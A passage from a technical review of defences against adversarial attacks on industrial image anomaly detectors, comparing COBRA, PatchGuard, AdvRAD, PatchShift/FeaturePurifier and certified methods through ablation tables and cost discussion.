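COBRA makes its own defective examples by distorting normal images, then uses them in adversarial training. Mirzaei and colleagues replaced these artificial defects with other kinds, and in one run removed them altogether. The results for MVTec AD, with an l-infinity budget of 2/255, are:

| Defective examples in training | Clean AUROC | Attacked AUROC |
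|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 10.8 |
| Rotated copies of normal images | 61.4 | 12.9 |
| Altered feature vectors instead of images (VOS) | 53.4 | 15.8 |
| Images from a generative adversarial network (GOE) | 58.1 | 25.3 |
| Images from a text-to-image model (Dream-OOD) | 68.6 | 36.4 |
| Images from a partly trained diffusion model (FITYMI) | 65.0 | 38.7 |
| Pieces cut from an image and pasted elsewhere in it | 86.2 | 70.8 |
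| COBRA's own distortions | 89.1 | 75.1 |

The increase from 10.8% to 75.1% seems to strongly support the argument that training without defects leaves a detector exposed. Artificial defects and adversarial training both seem necessary, since COBRA kept only 5.8% with artificial defects but no adversarial training.

However, the version trained without artificial defects has an AUROC of only 57.6% on clean images, which is close to guessing, and a sound attack can only lower that figure. The comparison therefore mixes two effects. Artificial defects taught COBRA to recognise faults at all, and may also have taught it to recognise them under attack. The other rows have the same problem, because only two kinds of artificial defect gave a clean AUROC above 70%, and those two also gave by far the best results under attack.

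The attack lowers performance by 46.8 points when the detector is trained without artificial defects, and by 14.0 points when it is trained with COBRA's own. The larger drop may partly reflect a weak starting point, because the ranking of normal and defective parts is easier to reverse when their scores already overlap.

Removing the artificial defects also changes what COBRA learns. One part of its training pushes each normal image away from its distorted copy, and another sorts images into two classes. Neither can work as designed with normal images alone. Even with the artificial defects in place, AUROC under attack depended heavily on the training objective. It was 40.4% when training only sorted images into two classes, and 58.7% with an ordinary contrastive objective, which pulls versions of the same image together and pushes different images apart.

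Results on other kinds of image count against missing defects as the whole cause. The same ablation covers three datasets in which the anomalies are other types of object:

| Dataset | No artificial defects, clean → attacked | COBRA's own, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 57.6 → 10.8 | 89.1 → 75.1 |
| ImageNet subset | 72.8 → 32.5 | 85.2 → 57.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.6 → 50.3 | 83.7 → 62.3 |
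| Fashion-MNIST | 82.4 → 71.7 | 93.1 → 89.6 |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training on normal images alone stopped the attack from reversing the ranking, but the attacked detector did no better than guessing. The same training gave real protection on Fashion-MNIST. Adding artificial defects to the training raised AUROC under attack by 64 points on MVTec AD but only 12 on CIFAR-10.

Several differences could explain this. Trousers differ from shoes across the whole image, while a scratched capsule differs from a good one in only a few patches. CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST images are also tiny, which gives the attacker fewer pixel values to manipulate, and both datasets have thousands of training images per class. The lack of defects in training seems to matter most when defects are small and normal images are few, as in most factories.

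### Adversarial training of existing detectors

A better test uses detectors that already work well on clean images. Cao and colleagues applied adversarial training on normal images to FastFlow and CFA, then attacked them on BTAD with a budget of 2/255. Under attack, FastFlow's AUROC was 4.9%, compared with 11.7% without the training, while CFA's rose from 15.2% to 26.4%. Their clean AUROCs stayed high, at 91.9% and 88.4%, so poor performance on clean images can't explain these failures.

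CFA's gain is less impressive when broken down by product, because about 60% of it comes from the one BTAD product where the undefended CFA already scored unusually well. On the other two products, the trained version reached 10.2% and 5.7%.

These results fit the missing-defects argument, but they also fit a simpler explanation. FastFlow normally keeps its feature extractor fixed and trains only the flow that follows it. If the extractor stayed fixed here too, adversarial training could not have repaired the features that the attack exploits.

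Nafez and colleagues adapted six detectors, using the most effective form of adversarial training they could find for each. They gave PatchCore an adversarially trained ResNet-50 extractor; adding attacked normal images to its memory bank brought no improvement. For ReContrast, they replaced both networks with attack-resistant ones and trained on attacked images. They adversarially trained SimpleNet and GeneralAD on their altered feature vectors, using attack-resistant extractors. They trained DRAEM and GLASS, which paste artificial defects into images, on images attacked with 100 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255.

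| Detector after adversarial training | Artificial defects | Clean AUROC, MVTec AD | Attacked AUROC, MVTec AD | Gain under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | None | 92.3 | 14.3 | 10.4 |
| ReContrast | None | 93.8 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| SimpleNet | In the features | 91.1 | 18.1 | 15.8 |
| GeneralAD | In the features | 84.6 | 24.7 | 11.0 |
| DRAEM | In the images | 83.0 | 19.2 | 14.1 |
| GLASS | In the images | 84.2 | 26.7 | 20.0 |

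PatchCore is the best single piece of evidence that training without defects leaves a detector exposed. It has an attack-resistant extractor and a clean AUROC of 92.3%, but it trains on no defective examples, and under attack it ranks 86% of normal-defective pairs in the wrong order. The two detectors without artificial defects average 9.7% AUROC under attack, compared with 21.4% for the two that alter features and 23.0% for the two that alter images. According to Nafez and colleagues, feature-level defects are weak because an altered feature vector has no corresponding image. The trainer therefore can't run a pixel attack on it, and the extractor learns nothing from it.

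Training only on normal parts explains only some of the vulnerability. DRAEM and GLASS both add artificial defects to their images and were trained on attacked versions of them, which should have protected them under this explanation, but they still end at 19.2% and 26.7%.

One possible reason is that their artificial defects are the wrong kind. Nafez and colleagues argue that the defects should stay close to normal images and fall on the part itself, not the background. Their own ablation suggests that this is a minor factor. PatchGuard scored 62.0% under attack when trained with GLASS's artificial defects, compared with 71.1% with its own, so those defects can't explain why GLASS scores only 26.7%.

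The choice of network makes a larger difference. PatchGuard uses a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and combines information across them. Nafez and colleagues replaced it with a ResNet-50 and kept the artificial defects and the adversarial training. The AUROC on clean images stayed at 88.1%, but the AUROC under attack dropped from 71.1% to 27.6%. With U-Net, a convolutional network designed for outlining objects, the AUROC under attack dropped to 15.1%.

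This comparison isn't entirely fair to convolutional networks. The ResNet-50 version scores each patch separately, so it can't use the surrounding image, and it ran with settings chosen for the transformer. COBRA reaches 75.1% with a small convolutional network, though at the easier budget of 2/255. Still, having defects to train on isn't enough, because how much a detector learns from them depends on the network and the training objective.

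Small perturbations also fool ordinary classifiers, even though these learn from labelled examples of every class. Researchers first developed adversarial training for such classifiers. Engineers can't simply apply it to an inspection system because the training data contains no examples of defects. Adding them would make adversarial training possible, but wouldn't by itself make the detector robust.

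The argument also implies that adversarial training on normal images should protect a detector from false alarms but leave it open to missed defects. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found the opposite imbalance in ATOM, a defence that was strong against attacks on outliers and weak against attacks on normal images. The published two-sided figures can't be used to test this prediction, so a test would need to attack the normal and defective images of a retrained PatchCore separately.

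### Does it help to spread attention?

Nafez and colleagues have a theory of why transformers resist attack. In an attention layer, each patch receives a weighted average of information from all patches. The layer may put nearly all the weight on a few patches or spread it across many. The theory is that spreading the weight widely makes the network harder to attack.

Their derivation asks how much an attacker must change the patch vectors X to produce a chosen harmful change R in the layer's output. With W for the matrix that transforms the vectors and S for the matrix of attention weights, they arrive at

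X − X̂ = W⁺ (R + W X̂ ΔS) S⁺

Here X̂ holds the attacked vectors, ΔS is the resulting change in the attention weights, and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse, the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that may not have one. They conclude that the required change is at most λ times the size of everything to the left of S⁺, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of S⁺. If each patch attends only to itself, λ is 1. Otherwise, they expect λ to be larger, so that the attacker needs a larger change.

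The conclusion doesn't follow, because "at most" gives only an upper limit on the perturbation needed for a successful attack, and a much smaller one might also work. Showing that a network is hard to attack requires a lower limit.

The formula also fails in the case that should favour the theory most. If every patch spreads its attention perfectly evenly, S is its own pseudo-inverse and λ is exactly 1, the same value as when each patch attends only to itself. The derivation also treats the part containing ΔS as if it didn't depend on the attack, and it covers only a single layer, not the rest of the network.

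A simple average shows what spreading can and can't do. PatchGuard divides each image into 256 patches. Suppose one patch gives equal attention to all of them and an attacker can shift each patch's vector by one unit:

| Attack on the 256 patches | Shift in their average |
|---|---|
| Only one patch shifts | 1/256 |
| All shift in random directions | about 1/16 |
| All shift in the same direction | 1 |

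Spreading attention across patches protects well against a change to one patch, but not at all against an attacker who shifts every patch the same way. An l-infinity budget lets the attacker alter every patch at once. Whether they can shift them all the same way depends on the network, and the derivation doesn't cover that.

The experiments are more persuasive. Nafez and colleagues sorted brain scans into five groups by how widely the network's attention was spread, and found that the attack did less damage in the groups with wider attention, both with and without adversarial training. This is only a correlation, and scans with wide attention may also have larger or clearer tumours, which could explain the result.

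Their ablation changes the attention directly. During training, PatchGuard adds up all the attention weights that are no larger than 1/256, the equal share, and penalises a small total. This moves weight towards neglected patches. The figures are for MVTec AD at 8/255:

| Version of PatchGuard | Clean AUROC | Attacked AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Without the attention term | 89.3 | 60.7 |
| With the attention term | 88.1 | 71.1 |
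| Attention term five times as strong | 80.1 | 64.1 |
| Sparse attention, without the term | 86.7 | 51.7 |
| Sparse attention, with the term | 85.6 | 63.0 |
| With the term but without adversarial training | 94.7 | 12.9 |

The term raises the result by about ten points under attack and lowers it by about one on clean images. The gain on VisA is similar, from 62.9% to 74.3%. Sparse attention, in which each patch attends to only some of the others, lowers the result by nine points, as the theory would predict. These consistent results suggest that wider attention helps, though the derivation doesn't explain why.

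Spreading attention helps only modestly. PatchGuard keeps 60.7% without the attention term, 33 points more than the ResNet-50 version. With the attention term but no adversarial training, the detector is nearly as exposed as any other.

### Whether more normal images would help

Factories usually have few images to train on. An MVTec AD category averages about 242 training images, compared with 5,000 per class in CIFAR-10. Mirzaei and colleagues cite a 2018 finding by Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues that learning to resist attacks takes more data than ordinary learning.

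The linear example suggests a reason. Suppose its weights of ±0.001 are all errors left over from fitting the detector on too few images. On an unaltered image these errors mostly cancel, so they barely lower the clean AUROC, but an attacker can make them all add up. Such errors typically shrink with the square root of the number of images, so going from 242 images to 5,000 would reduce the attacker's shift from 1.54 to about 0.34. A training set that is large enough for good clean results can therefore be far too small for good results under attack.

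The evidence from industrial detectors is less clear. VisA has about 800 normal images per product, counting test images, and MVTec AD has about 270, yet neither PatchGuard nor COBRA does much better on VisA. Under attack, PatchGuard scores 74.3% on VisA and 71.1% on MVTec AD, while COBRA scores 73.8% on VisA and 75.1% on MVTec AD. Both train their main network from random weights, so neither relies on a large outside dataset to make up for a shortage of normal images.

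Performance on individual categories doesn't track the number of training images either. MVTec AD has only 60 training images of toothbrushes, but toothbrushes are PatchGuard's best category under attack, at 90.6%. The dataset has 320 training images of screws, and PatchGuard barely separates good screws from defective ones even without an attack. These cases don't show that data is unimportant, because the toothbrush test set is small and a screw photographed at any angle is harder to inspect than a toothbrush in a fixed position.

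Artificial defects may partly make up for the shortage. COBRA applies new distortions to its normal images at every training step, so a few hundred photographs yield very many different defective examples. But the distortions don't widen the range of normal parts, so the network still isn't trained on harmless variations missing from the photographs.

The effects of the amount of training data and the lack of defects in it are hard to separate by comparing datasets, because the products differ in many other ways. Training one detector on a quarter, a half and all of a single product's normal images, with and without artificial defects, would show how much each contributes to the detector's vulnerability.

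## Choosing a defence and counting its cost

Four published defences keep an AUROC of 71–81% on MVTec AD under the attacks their developers chose, while most undefended detectors fall below 15%. COBRA and PatchGuard require a new network trained on attacked images, which makes them less accurate on ordinary photographs. AdvRAD requires a separate diffusion model for each product. PatchShift and FeaturePurifier work as a pair, adding processing steps around an unchanged feature extractor.

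### COBRA: retraining on distorted images

Mirzaei and colleagues make COBRA's artificial defects by applying at least two randomly chosen severe distortions to a normal image, one after another. The distortions include shuffling the four quarters of the image, erasing a rectangle, heavy blurring and rotating by up to 90 degrees.

Some distorted photographs still show a good part, such as a screw turned by 40 degrees, and labelling them defective would mislead the network. COBRA therefore uses a likelihood filter. Before the main training, a separate network learns to recognise which distortion produced an image. COBRA passes the original training images through this network and fits a mixture of Gaussians to the resulting vectors. A distorted image counts as a defect only if it is less likely under this mixture than about 95% of the normal training images. Otherwise COBRA distorts it again.

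The filter raises COBRA's AUROC on MVTec AD from 76.0% to 89.1% on clean images and from 68.2% to 75.1% under attack. On VisA, it raises the AUROC under attack from 47.9% to 73.8% but lowers the clean AUROC from 78.4% to 75.2%. Moving the filter's cut-off from 5% to anywhere between 2% and 20% changes the AUROC under attack on MVTec AD by only about one point.

The main training uses a modified contrastive loss. The ordinary version also pushes pairs of good parts apart. Mirzaei and colleagues call these "spurious negative pairs", because a detector should keep good parts close together. COBRA puts extra weight on "opposite pairs", each made up of an image and its own distorted version. Training uses two lightly altered copies of each image, and for one of them the loss is

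loss = −log [ (e^(s⁺/t) − e^(s⁻/t)) / Σ e^(s/t) ]

Here s⁺ is the copy's similarity to the other copy of the same image, s⁻ is its similarity to the distorted version, and t is a constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The sum covers the other images in the training batch. The ordinary loss lacks the subtracted term.

The sum still includes pairs of good parts, so COBRA weakens the effect of spurious pairs without removing it. Supervised contrastive learning avoids these pairs by treating any two normal images as a match, but it reaches only 60.5% under attack, compared with 68.2% for COBRA's contrastive loss alone. The extra push between a part and its distorted version therefore seems to matter more than avoiding spurious pairs. Adding a classifier that separates normal images from distorted ones raises COBRA's result to 75.1%.

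An implementation of this formula needs to handle the case where the distorted version is at least as similar as the matching copy, because the numerator is then zero or negative and the logarithm is undefined.

During training, ten-step PGD attacks both normal and distorted images, and COBRA learns to keep each attacked image close to its original. The paper gives the training budget as 4/255 in one place but 2/255 for large images in another, so anyone reproducing the results should try both.

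Training with a ten-step attack takes roughly ten times as long as usual, because each update needs ten extra forward and backward passes through the network. Inspection stays fast because COBRA runs the network only once and then finds the most similar normal training image. The lower that similarity, the higher the anomaly score. COBRA gives one score for the whole image and no heat map.

Adversarial training lowers COBRA's clean AUROC on MVTec AD from 95.2% to 89.1%. This means the share of pairs of defective and normal images that it ranks in the wrong order rises from 4.8% to 10.9%, even when nobody attacks. The result is unusable for some products, with a clean AUROC of 57.7% on pills and 60.7% on carpets.

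### PatchGuard: distorting a known area

PatchGuard, designed by Nafez and colleagues, distorts only a small area of each photograph and records which pixels lie inside it. To place this artificial defect on the part and not the background, it uses Grad-CAM, a technique that maps which areas of an image most influenced a network's output. PatchGuard makes one map for the original photograph and one for each of three mildly altered copies, such as ones with changed colours. It then multiplies the four maps, which leaves high values only where all four are high.

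PatchGuard then picks a point in the highlighted area and draws a rectangle around it, tilted by up to 45 degrees. The rectangle's width and height are each between 5% and 30% of the image's. PatchGuard then severely distorts only the pixels inside the rectangle. Its 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels correspond to an image of 224 by 224, so the shortest possible side is about 11 pixels. Hairline scratches are thinner, so a factory that needs to catch them may want to allow narrower rectangles.

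Because the location of each artificial defect is known, PatchGuard can train on every patch separately. A patch counts as defective if the rectangle covers more than 5% of it, which means at least ten of its 196 pixels. The loss sums the classification errors over all patches and includes the term that spreads attention. Like COBRA, PatchGuard attacks its training images with ten-step PGD, but it uses a budget of 8/255.

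At that budget, PatchGuard's image-level AUROC on MVTec AD is 88.1% on clean images and 71.1% under attack. The pixel-level AUROC of its heat maps is 92.7% on clean images and 73.8% under attack. Adversarial training lowers the clean image-level AUROC by 6.6 points, from 94.7%. The drop is 5.4 points on VisA and 6.0 on BTAD.

A larger network does not improve PatchGuard's protection. Under attack, it scores 71.1% with the small version of its vision transformer, 71.0% with the base version and 70.6% with the large one, so a factory can save computation by choosing the smallest. Retraining the same design can change the result by several points. When Khan and Krawczyk reran PatchGuard, they measured 92.7% on clean images and 68.3% under a 20-step attack.

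### How realistic artificial defects need to be

Nafez and colleagues also trained PatchGuard with artificial defects from four other methods and left the rest of the system unchanged. Each cell gives the clean AUROC, then the AUROC under attack at 8/255.

| Source of artificial defects | How it alters a normal image | MVTec AD | VisA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CutPaste | Copies a piece of the image to another place | 79.1 → 60.3 | 74.4 → 61.5 |
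| FPI | Mixes in a patch from another image | 78.9 → 62.1 | 75.1 → 64.3 |
| NSA | Blends in a patch so that its edges do not show | 81.7 → 66.5 | 83.1 → 65.4 |
| GLASS | Adds an outside texture | 83.2 → 62.0 | 84.0 → 68.7 |
| PatchGuard | Distorts an area on the part itself | 88.1 → 71.1 | 88.5 → 74.3 |

PatchGuard's artificial defects give the best results in every column, but they don't make the attack less damaging. On MVTec AD, the attack lowers the score of the detector trained with PatchGuard's defects by 17.0 points, and that of the detector trained with NSA's by 15.2. Better artificial defects seem to help mainly by teaching the network to recognise defects, which raises its score both on clean images and under attack.

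Newer methods create artificial defects with generative models. Mirzaei and colleagues compared three of these methods with COBRA's distortions. They used the Fréchet inception distance (FID) to measure how far the generated images are from normal ones, where lower means closer, and also scored the images' variety, where higher means more varied. The AUROCs are for COBRA trained on each kind of image and attacked at 2/255.

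| Source of artificial defects | MVTec AD: FID | Variety | Attacked AUROC | ImageNet subset: FID | Variety | Attacked AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COBRA's distortions | 129 | 0.84 | 75.1 | 107 | 0.58 | 57.0 |
| FITYMI, a partly trained diffusion model | 163 | 0.29 | 38.7 | 145 | 0.38 | 47.2 |
| Dream-OOD, a text-to-image model | 227 | 0.75 | 36.4 | 98 | 0.87 | 64.1 |
| GOE, a generative adversarial network | 245 | 0.53 | 25.3 | 118 | 0.64 | 60.4 |

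On MVTec AD, ranking the four methods by attacked AUROC gives the same order as ranking them by closeness to normal images. On the ImageNet subset, where the anomalies are other kinds of object, the AUROC ranking matches the ranking by variety instead. This makes sense because a scratched capsule looks almost the same as a good one, while a different object could look like almost anything. With only four methods, though, any one such match has about a 1 in 24 chance of occurring at random.

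RODEO, an earlier defence, also trains on attacked artificial anomalies. In tests by Nafez and colleagues at 8/255, it scored 61.0% under attack on brain scans but only 4.9% on MVTec AD. Artificial anomalies that work for one kind of image can therefore fail on another.

FID compares the artificial defects with normal images, so it doesn't measure how closely those defects resemble real ones. A factory with even a few photographs of real defects should keep them out of training and use them to choose between methods.

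### Cleaning the image before detection

A factory might prefer to keep its detector and remove the perturbation from the image first. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2022, adds random noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and the perturbation together. Cao and colleagues placed it in front of CFA and varied the amount of noise, measured in steps out of 1,000. Each cell gives the AUROC on clean images, followed by the AUROC under attack at 2/255.

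| Noise steps | MVTec AD | VisA | BTAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93.2 → 22.7 | 89.0 → 4.2 | 93.2 → 41.8 |
| 25 | 89.6 → 42.4 | 84.2 → 30.8 | 92.1 → 68.5 |
| 50 | 85.3 → 50.3 | 79.4 → 38.0 | 91.2 → 72.8 |
| 100 | 78.7 → 53.2 | 70.6 → 34.3 | 89.8 → 74.6 |
| 200 | 68.3 → 50.0 | 60.4 → 33.6 | 86.4 → 72.9 |
| 300 | 63.0 → 49.6 | 56.0 → 40.0 | 77.7 → 61.6 |

With the usual settings for a diffusion model of this kind, five steps add noise with a standard deviation of about 3 grey levels. This is close to the size of the attack, so much of the perturbation survives. A hundred steps add about 43 grey levels, which hides the perturbation but also many defects. Because the diffusion model was trained only on good parts, it fills the hidden areas with normal material. In one example from Cao and colleagues, it removes the coloured stain from a piece of leather, so the detector receives a picture of good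 leather.

On MVTec AD, no amount of noise gives good results both with and without an attack, except on some products. With 100 steps, the detector scores 98.5% on clean images of bottles and 95.6% under attack, perhaps because many bottle defects are too large for the model to repair. Screws are at the other extreme, with 53.7% and 15.7%.

### AdvRAD: using the repair as the score

AdvRAD, the detector by Cao and colleagues described in the first section, scores an image by how much a diffusion model changes it. It can remove both the perturbation and the defect, so it doesn't have to separate them.

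AdvRAD adds 100 steps' worth of noise ε to the image x all at once. If ε̂ is the network's estimate of that noise and x̃ is the restored image, the noise formula from the first section gives

x̃ − x = √((1 − ᾱ) / ᾱ) · (ε − ε̂)

The difference between the two images is therefore the network's error in estimating the noise, multiplied by a constant. To hide a defect, an attacker has to make this estimate accurate where the part is faulty, without knowing which random noise AdvRAD will draw. AdvRAD draws new noise on each run, so the same photograph gets a slightly different score each time.

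AdvRAD combines the differences at the four image sizes, smooths the result, and subtracts the average error map of the normal training images so that areas that are always hard to restore count for less. The anomaly score is the largest remaining deviation, positive or negative.

On MVTec AD, AdvRAD reaches 93.9% on clean images and 81.1% under attack at 2/255. It reaches 96.3% and 81.3% on VisA, and 93.2% and 87.8% on BTAD. AdvRAD has no undefended version, so how much clean accuracy it loses depends on which detector it is compared with. Its clean accuracy is 5.3 points lower than CFA's on MVTec AD but 6.1 points higher on VisA.

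AdvRAD's results are also relevant to the missing-defects argument, because it trains only on normal parts, with neither artificial defects nor adversarial training, and still keeps most of its accuracy under this attack. Training with noise is not enough by itself. When Cao and colleagues trained FastFlow and CFA on images with added Gaussian noise, the two models' AUROCs under attack averaged 0.5% and 2.7% across four products.

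AdvRAD is weakest on cables and pills. Under attack, its AUROC falls from 79.2% to 38.9% on cables, which are difficult even without an attack, and from 94.4% to 39.0% on pills. Fine detail may be part of the problem with pills, since their clean AUROC drops from 97.2% with 50 noise steps to 68.6% with 300. DiffPure with CFA does better under attack on both products, reaching 63.4% on cables and 44.4% on pills with 300 steps.

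The best amount of noise varies between products. Doubling the number of steps to 200 raises detection performance on clean images from 73.8% to 82.7% for carpets but lowers it from 99.3% to 80.8% for screws. Tuning this setting for a product requires pictures of its defects, which many factories don't have.

Cao and colleagues trained a separate model for each MVTec AD product, using 30,000 updates of two images each. Inspecting an image took 0.5 seconds on a Tesla K80, an old graphics card. Removing the noise in 100 steps took 46 seconds and was no more accurate on the three products they tried it on. A production line that inspects more than two parts per second would need faster hardware or several cards.

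Earlier defences built on autoencoders were much less accurate. APAE, from Goodge and colleagues in 2020, adjusts the compressed code by gradient descent to find a better reconstruction, then rescales the errors of individual features. PLS, from Lo and colleagues in 2021, restricts the code to the main directions in which normal images vary. In Cao and colleagues' tests on MVTec AD at 2/255, APAE scored 64.7% on clean images and 29.9% under attack, and PLS scored 46.4% and 16.0%. Mirzaei and colleagues measured 63.6% and 24.4% for PLS, so its exact accuracy is uncertain, but both sets of results are too low for factory use. PLS did much better on handwritten digits, with 97.8% on clean images and 83.1% under attack, but its success on these simpler images evidently did not carry over to industrial parts.

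### PatchShift and FeaturePurifier: keeping the extractor

Khan and Krawczyk designed their defence for AnomalyDINO-type detectors. It has two parts, which a factory can use separately.

PatchShift exploits the fixed grid along which DINOv2 cuts an image into patches. An attacker tunes the perturbation to this grid, and shifting the image by a few pixels misaligns the perturbation with the grid. PatchShift makes eight views of each test image, leaving the first in place and shifting the others by a random distance of up to seven pixels in each direction. The detector produces a map of patch distances for every view, and PatchShift takes the median of the maps at each position. Unlike an average, the median ignores a few extreme values from views in which the attack still works.

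The shifts can hide defects at the edge of the image. A view shifted sideways fits only 31 columns of patches instead of 32, so at least the seven rightmost pixel columns are lost. The same happens at the bottom. A defect confined to such a strip would be missing from most of the eight views, so the median would discard it. Photographing the part with a margin around it avoids the problem.

FeaturePurifier is a small network that corrects each feature vector p before the detector compares it with the memory bank:

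h(p) = p + V₂ · max(0, V₁p + c₁) + c₂

The matrices V₁ and V₂ and the vectors c₁ and c₂ are the trainable weights, about 296,000 in all. V₂ and c₂ start at zero, so the network initially changes nothing. For training, Khan and Krawczyk make five altered copies of each reference image, one with a ten-step PGD attack and four with Gaussian noise. If p is the clean vector of a patch and p̃ the altered one, the training minimises the average of

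‖h(p̃) − p‖² + ‖h(p) − p‖²

The first term teaches the network to undo the alteration, and the second to leave clean vectors alone.

The attacked copies used in Khan and Krawczyk's defence come from their DistanceProbe, which trains on 50 normal images besides the references. A factory that follows the published procedure with four references therefore needs 54 photographs. The defence needs only the references, as Khan and Krawczyk say, if the factory attacks the memory-bank distance directly.

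With four references and a budget of 8/255, the two parts together raise the attacked AUROC on MVTec AD from 25.8% to 76.2% and the clean AUROC from 97.5% to 97.7%. On VisA, the defence reaches 61.8% under attack and lowers the clean AUROC from 91.2% to 89.5%. On MPDD, it reaches 59.4% under attack and lowers the clean AUROC from 78.7% to 76.3%. Extra references help much more with the defence than without it. With the defence, the attacked AUROC on MVTec AD rises from 65.1% with one reference to 82.6% with eight.

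The two parts do different jobs, as these results under attack show. PRO, or per-region overlap, measures the quality of the heat map.

| Defence | MVTec AD: image AUROC | PRO | VisA: image AUROC | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchShift alone | 53.7 | 40.1 | 46.5 | 62.0 |
| FeaturePurifier alone | 78.4 | 52.8 | 62.5 | 59.6 |
| Both | 76.2 | 64.4 | 61.8 | 72.1 |

For accepting or rejecting a part, FeaturePurifier alone is slightly better than FeaturePurifier and PatchShift together. It also needs much less computation, because PatchShift runs DINOv2 and the memory-bank search eight times for each image. PatchShift is worth the extra computation if workers rely on the heat map. A larger DINOv2 model would take more computing time and reduce the protection. The two larger versions that Khan and Krawczyk tried had AUROCs of 68.0% and 69.8% under attack.

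FeaturePurifier also trains only on normal images. Its results, like AdvRAD's, suggest that such training doesn't rule out protection, but they come from a 20-step attack, much shorter than the 1,000-step attack used to test PatchGuard.

### Defences with a guarantee

Instead of relying on tests with particular attacks, randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee against every l2 perturbation up to a certain length. The detector scores many copies of an image, each with different Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and follows the majority decision. If a share p of all possible noisy copies votes for that decision, no perturbation shorter than

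R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change it. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, for example 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%. With σ = 0.125 and a 99% majority, the guaranteed radius is 0.29.

A perturbation moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the copies with opposite votes, and the centre lies Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from it. To win half the votes, the attacker has to move the centre to the boundary, which takes a perturbation of length R.

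Cao and colleagues apply this formula to AdvRAD and claim in their theorem that the average score, as well as the majority vote, stays on the same side of the threshold. The formula guarantees only the vote. If the threshold is 0.5, and 60% of the noisy copies score 0.6 while the rest score 0, the majority is above the threshold but the average is 0.36, even without an attack. A factory that wants the guarantee should use the majority vote.

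To calculate a certified AUROC, Cao and colleagues go through all thresholds and count a decision as correct only if its guaranteed radius covers the perturbation. Because they also describe making each decision from the average score, their figures are reliable guarantees only if a majority vote would give the same decisions. These are the results for two products:

| Product | σ | No perturbation | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 |
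|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 0.0625 | 99.9 | 95.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottle | 0.125 | 99.9 | 97.8 | 92.0 | 0 |
| Bottle | 0.25 | 66.5 | 47.3 | 28.8 | 12.4 |
| Grid | 0.0625 | 100 | 99.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Grid | 0.125 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 0 |
| Grid | 0.25 | 99.6 | 99.2 | 98.2 | 98.2 |

More noise extends the guarantee but can hide the defects. Bottles suffer badly at σ = 0.25, while grids hardly change.

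The zeros probably reflect the number of noisy copies rather than a sudden failure of the detector. If 100 copies all vote the same way, a tester can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 93.3%, which limits the radius to 1.5σ. Every zero in the table is at 1.6σ or beyond. Reaching 1.6σ at that confidence would take at least 123 unanimous copies, or about a minute per part at half a second per copy.

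The guarantee covers only very small perturbations. On a 256 by 256 image, an l-infinity attack at 2/255 can have an l2 length of 3.48, which is 17 times the largest radius in the table. Covering an attack of that length with a 99% majority would require σ = 1.5, which is more than the range from black to white.

OCSDF gets its guarantee from the network itself, in one pass and without repeated noise. It learns a signed distance, which is positive on one side of the boundary around the normal images and negative on the other. Its layers are constrained so that the output can't change by more than the l2 length of a change to the input. If a part's score is 0.3 above the threshold, no perturbation shorter than 0.3 can bring it down to the threshold.

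The same limit weakens the network's response to small defects, which is consistent with OCSDF's low clean AUROC on MVTec AD. Mirzaei and colleagues also measured its AUROC at only 53.0% on clean VisA images, compared with 96.1% on handwritten digits. The guarantee still holds on industrial images, but the decisions it covers are often wrong even without an attack.

### Comparing the costs

A factory with a detector like AnomalyDINO can try FeaturePurifier first, because it needs little training and barely affects accuracy on unattacked images. PatchGuard suits a factory that has a few hundred normal images per product, needs a heat map and can accept more errors in normal operation. AdvRAD is an option if it works on the factory's product and inspection can take longer.

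The table gives results for MVTec AD, grouped by l-infinity budget. Figures from different groups are not comparable, and the attacks differ in strength even within a group. A dash means the papers give no figure.

| Budget | Defence | Clean AUROC, without → with defence | Attacked AUROC | PGD steps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | COBRA | 95.2 → 89.1 | 75.1 | 1,000 × 10 starts | Adversarial training of a new network |
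| 2/255 | AdvRAD | – → 93.9 | 81.1 | – | A diffusion model per product; 0.5 seconds per image on an old card |
| 2/255 | OCSDF | – → 58.7 | 7.0 | 1,000 × 10 starts | Low clean accuracy |
| 2/255 | APAE | – → 64.7 | 29.9 | – | Low clean accuracy; repeated adjustment of the code for each image |
| 2/255 | PLS | – → 46.4 | 16.0 | – | Low clean accuracy |
| 8/255 | COBRA | 95.2 → 89.1 | 34.2 | 1,000 | Adversarial training of a new network, at a smaller budget |
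| 8/255 | PatchGuard | 94.7 → 88.1 | 71.1 | 1,000 | Adversarial training of a new network |
| 8/255 | FeaturePurifier, 4 references | – | 78.4 | 20 | A small extra network; 50 more normal images |
| 8/255 | PatchShift and FeaturePurifier, 4 references | 97.5 → 97.7 | 76.2 | 20 | The same, plus eight extractor passes per image |

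## Checking whether a reported robustness is real

When an attack fails, either no damaging perturbation exists within the budget or one exists and the attack missed it. The attacked AUROC looks the same in both cases, so the reliability of a published figure depends on the strength of the attack.

### The same detector under two attacks

Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification in DINOv2-based Few-Shot Anomaly Detection*, attacked an AnomalyDINO-type detector with a single gradient step, using the gradient of a linear classifier that labelled each patch as normal or defective. In the revised version, they took 20 steps and instead used the DistanceProbe, a small network that predicts distances to the memory bank. Both attacks had a budget of 8/255, and the clean AUROCs in the two versions agree.

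| Dataset | Reference images | Clean AUROC | One step, linear classifier | 20 steps, DistanceProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 1 | 96.5 | 61.1 | 20.8 |
| MVTec AD | 4 | 97.5 | 59.7 | 25.8 |
| MVTec AD | 8 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 23.5 |
| VisA | 1 | 85.7 | 52.8 | 21.2 |
| VisA | 4 | 91.2 | 52.2 | 24.9 |
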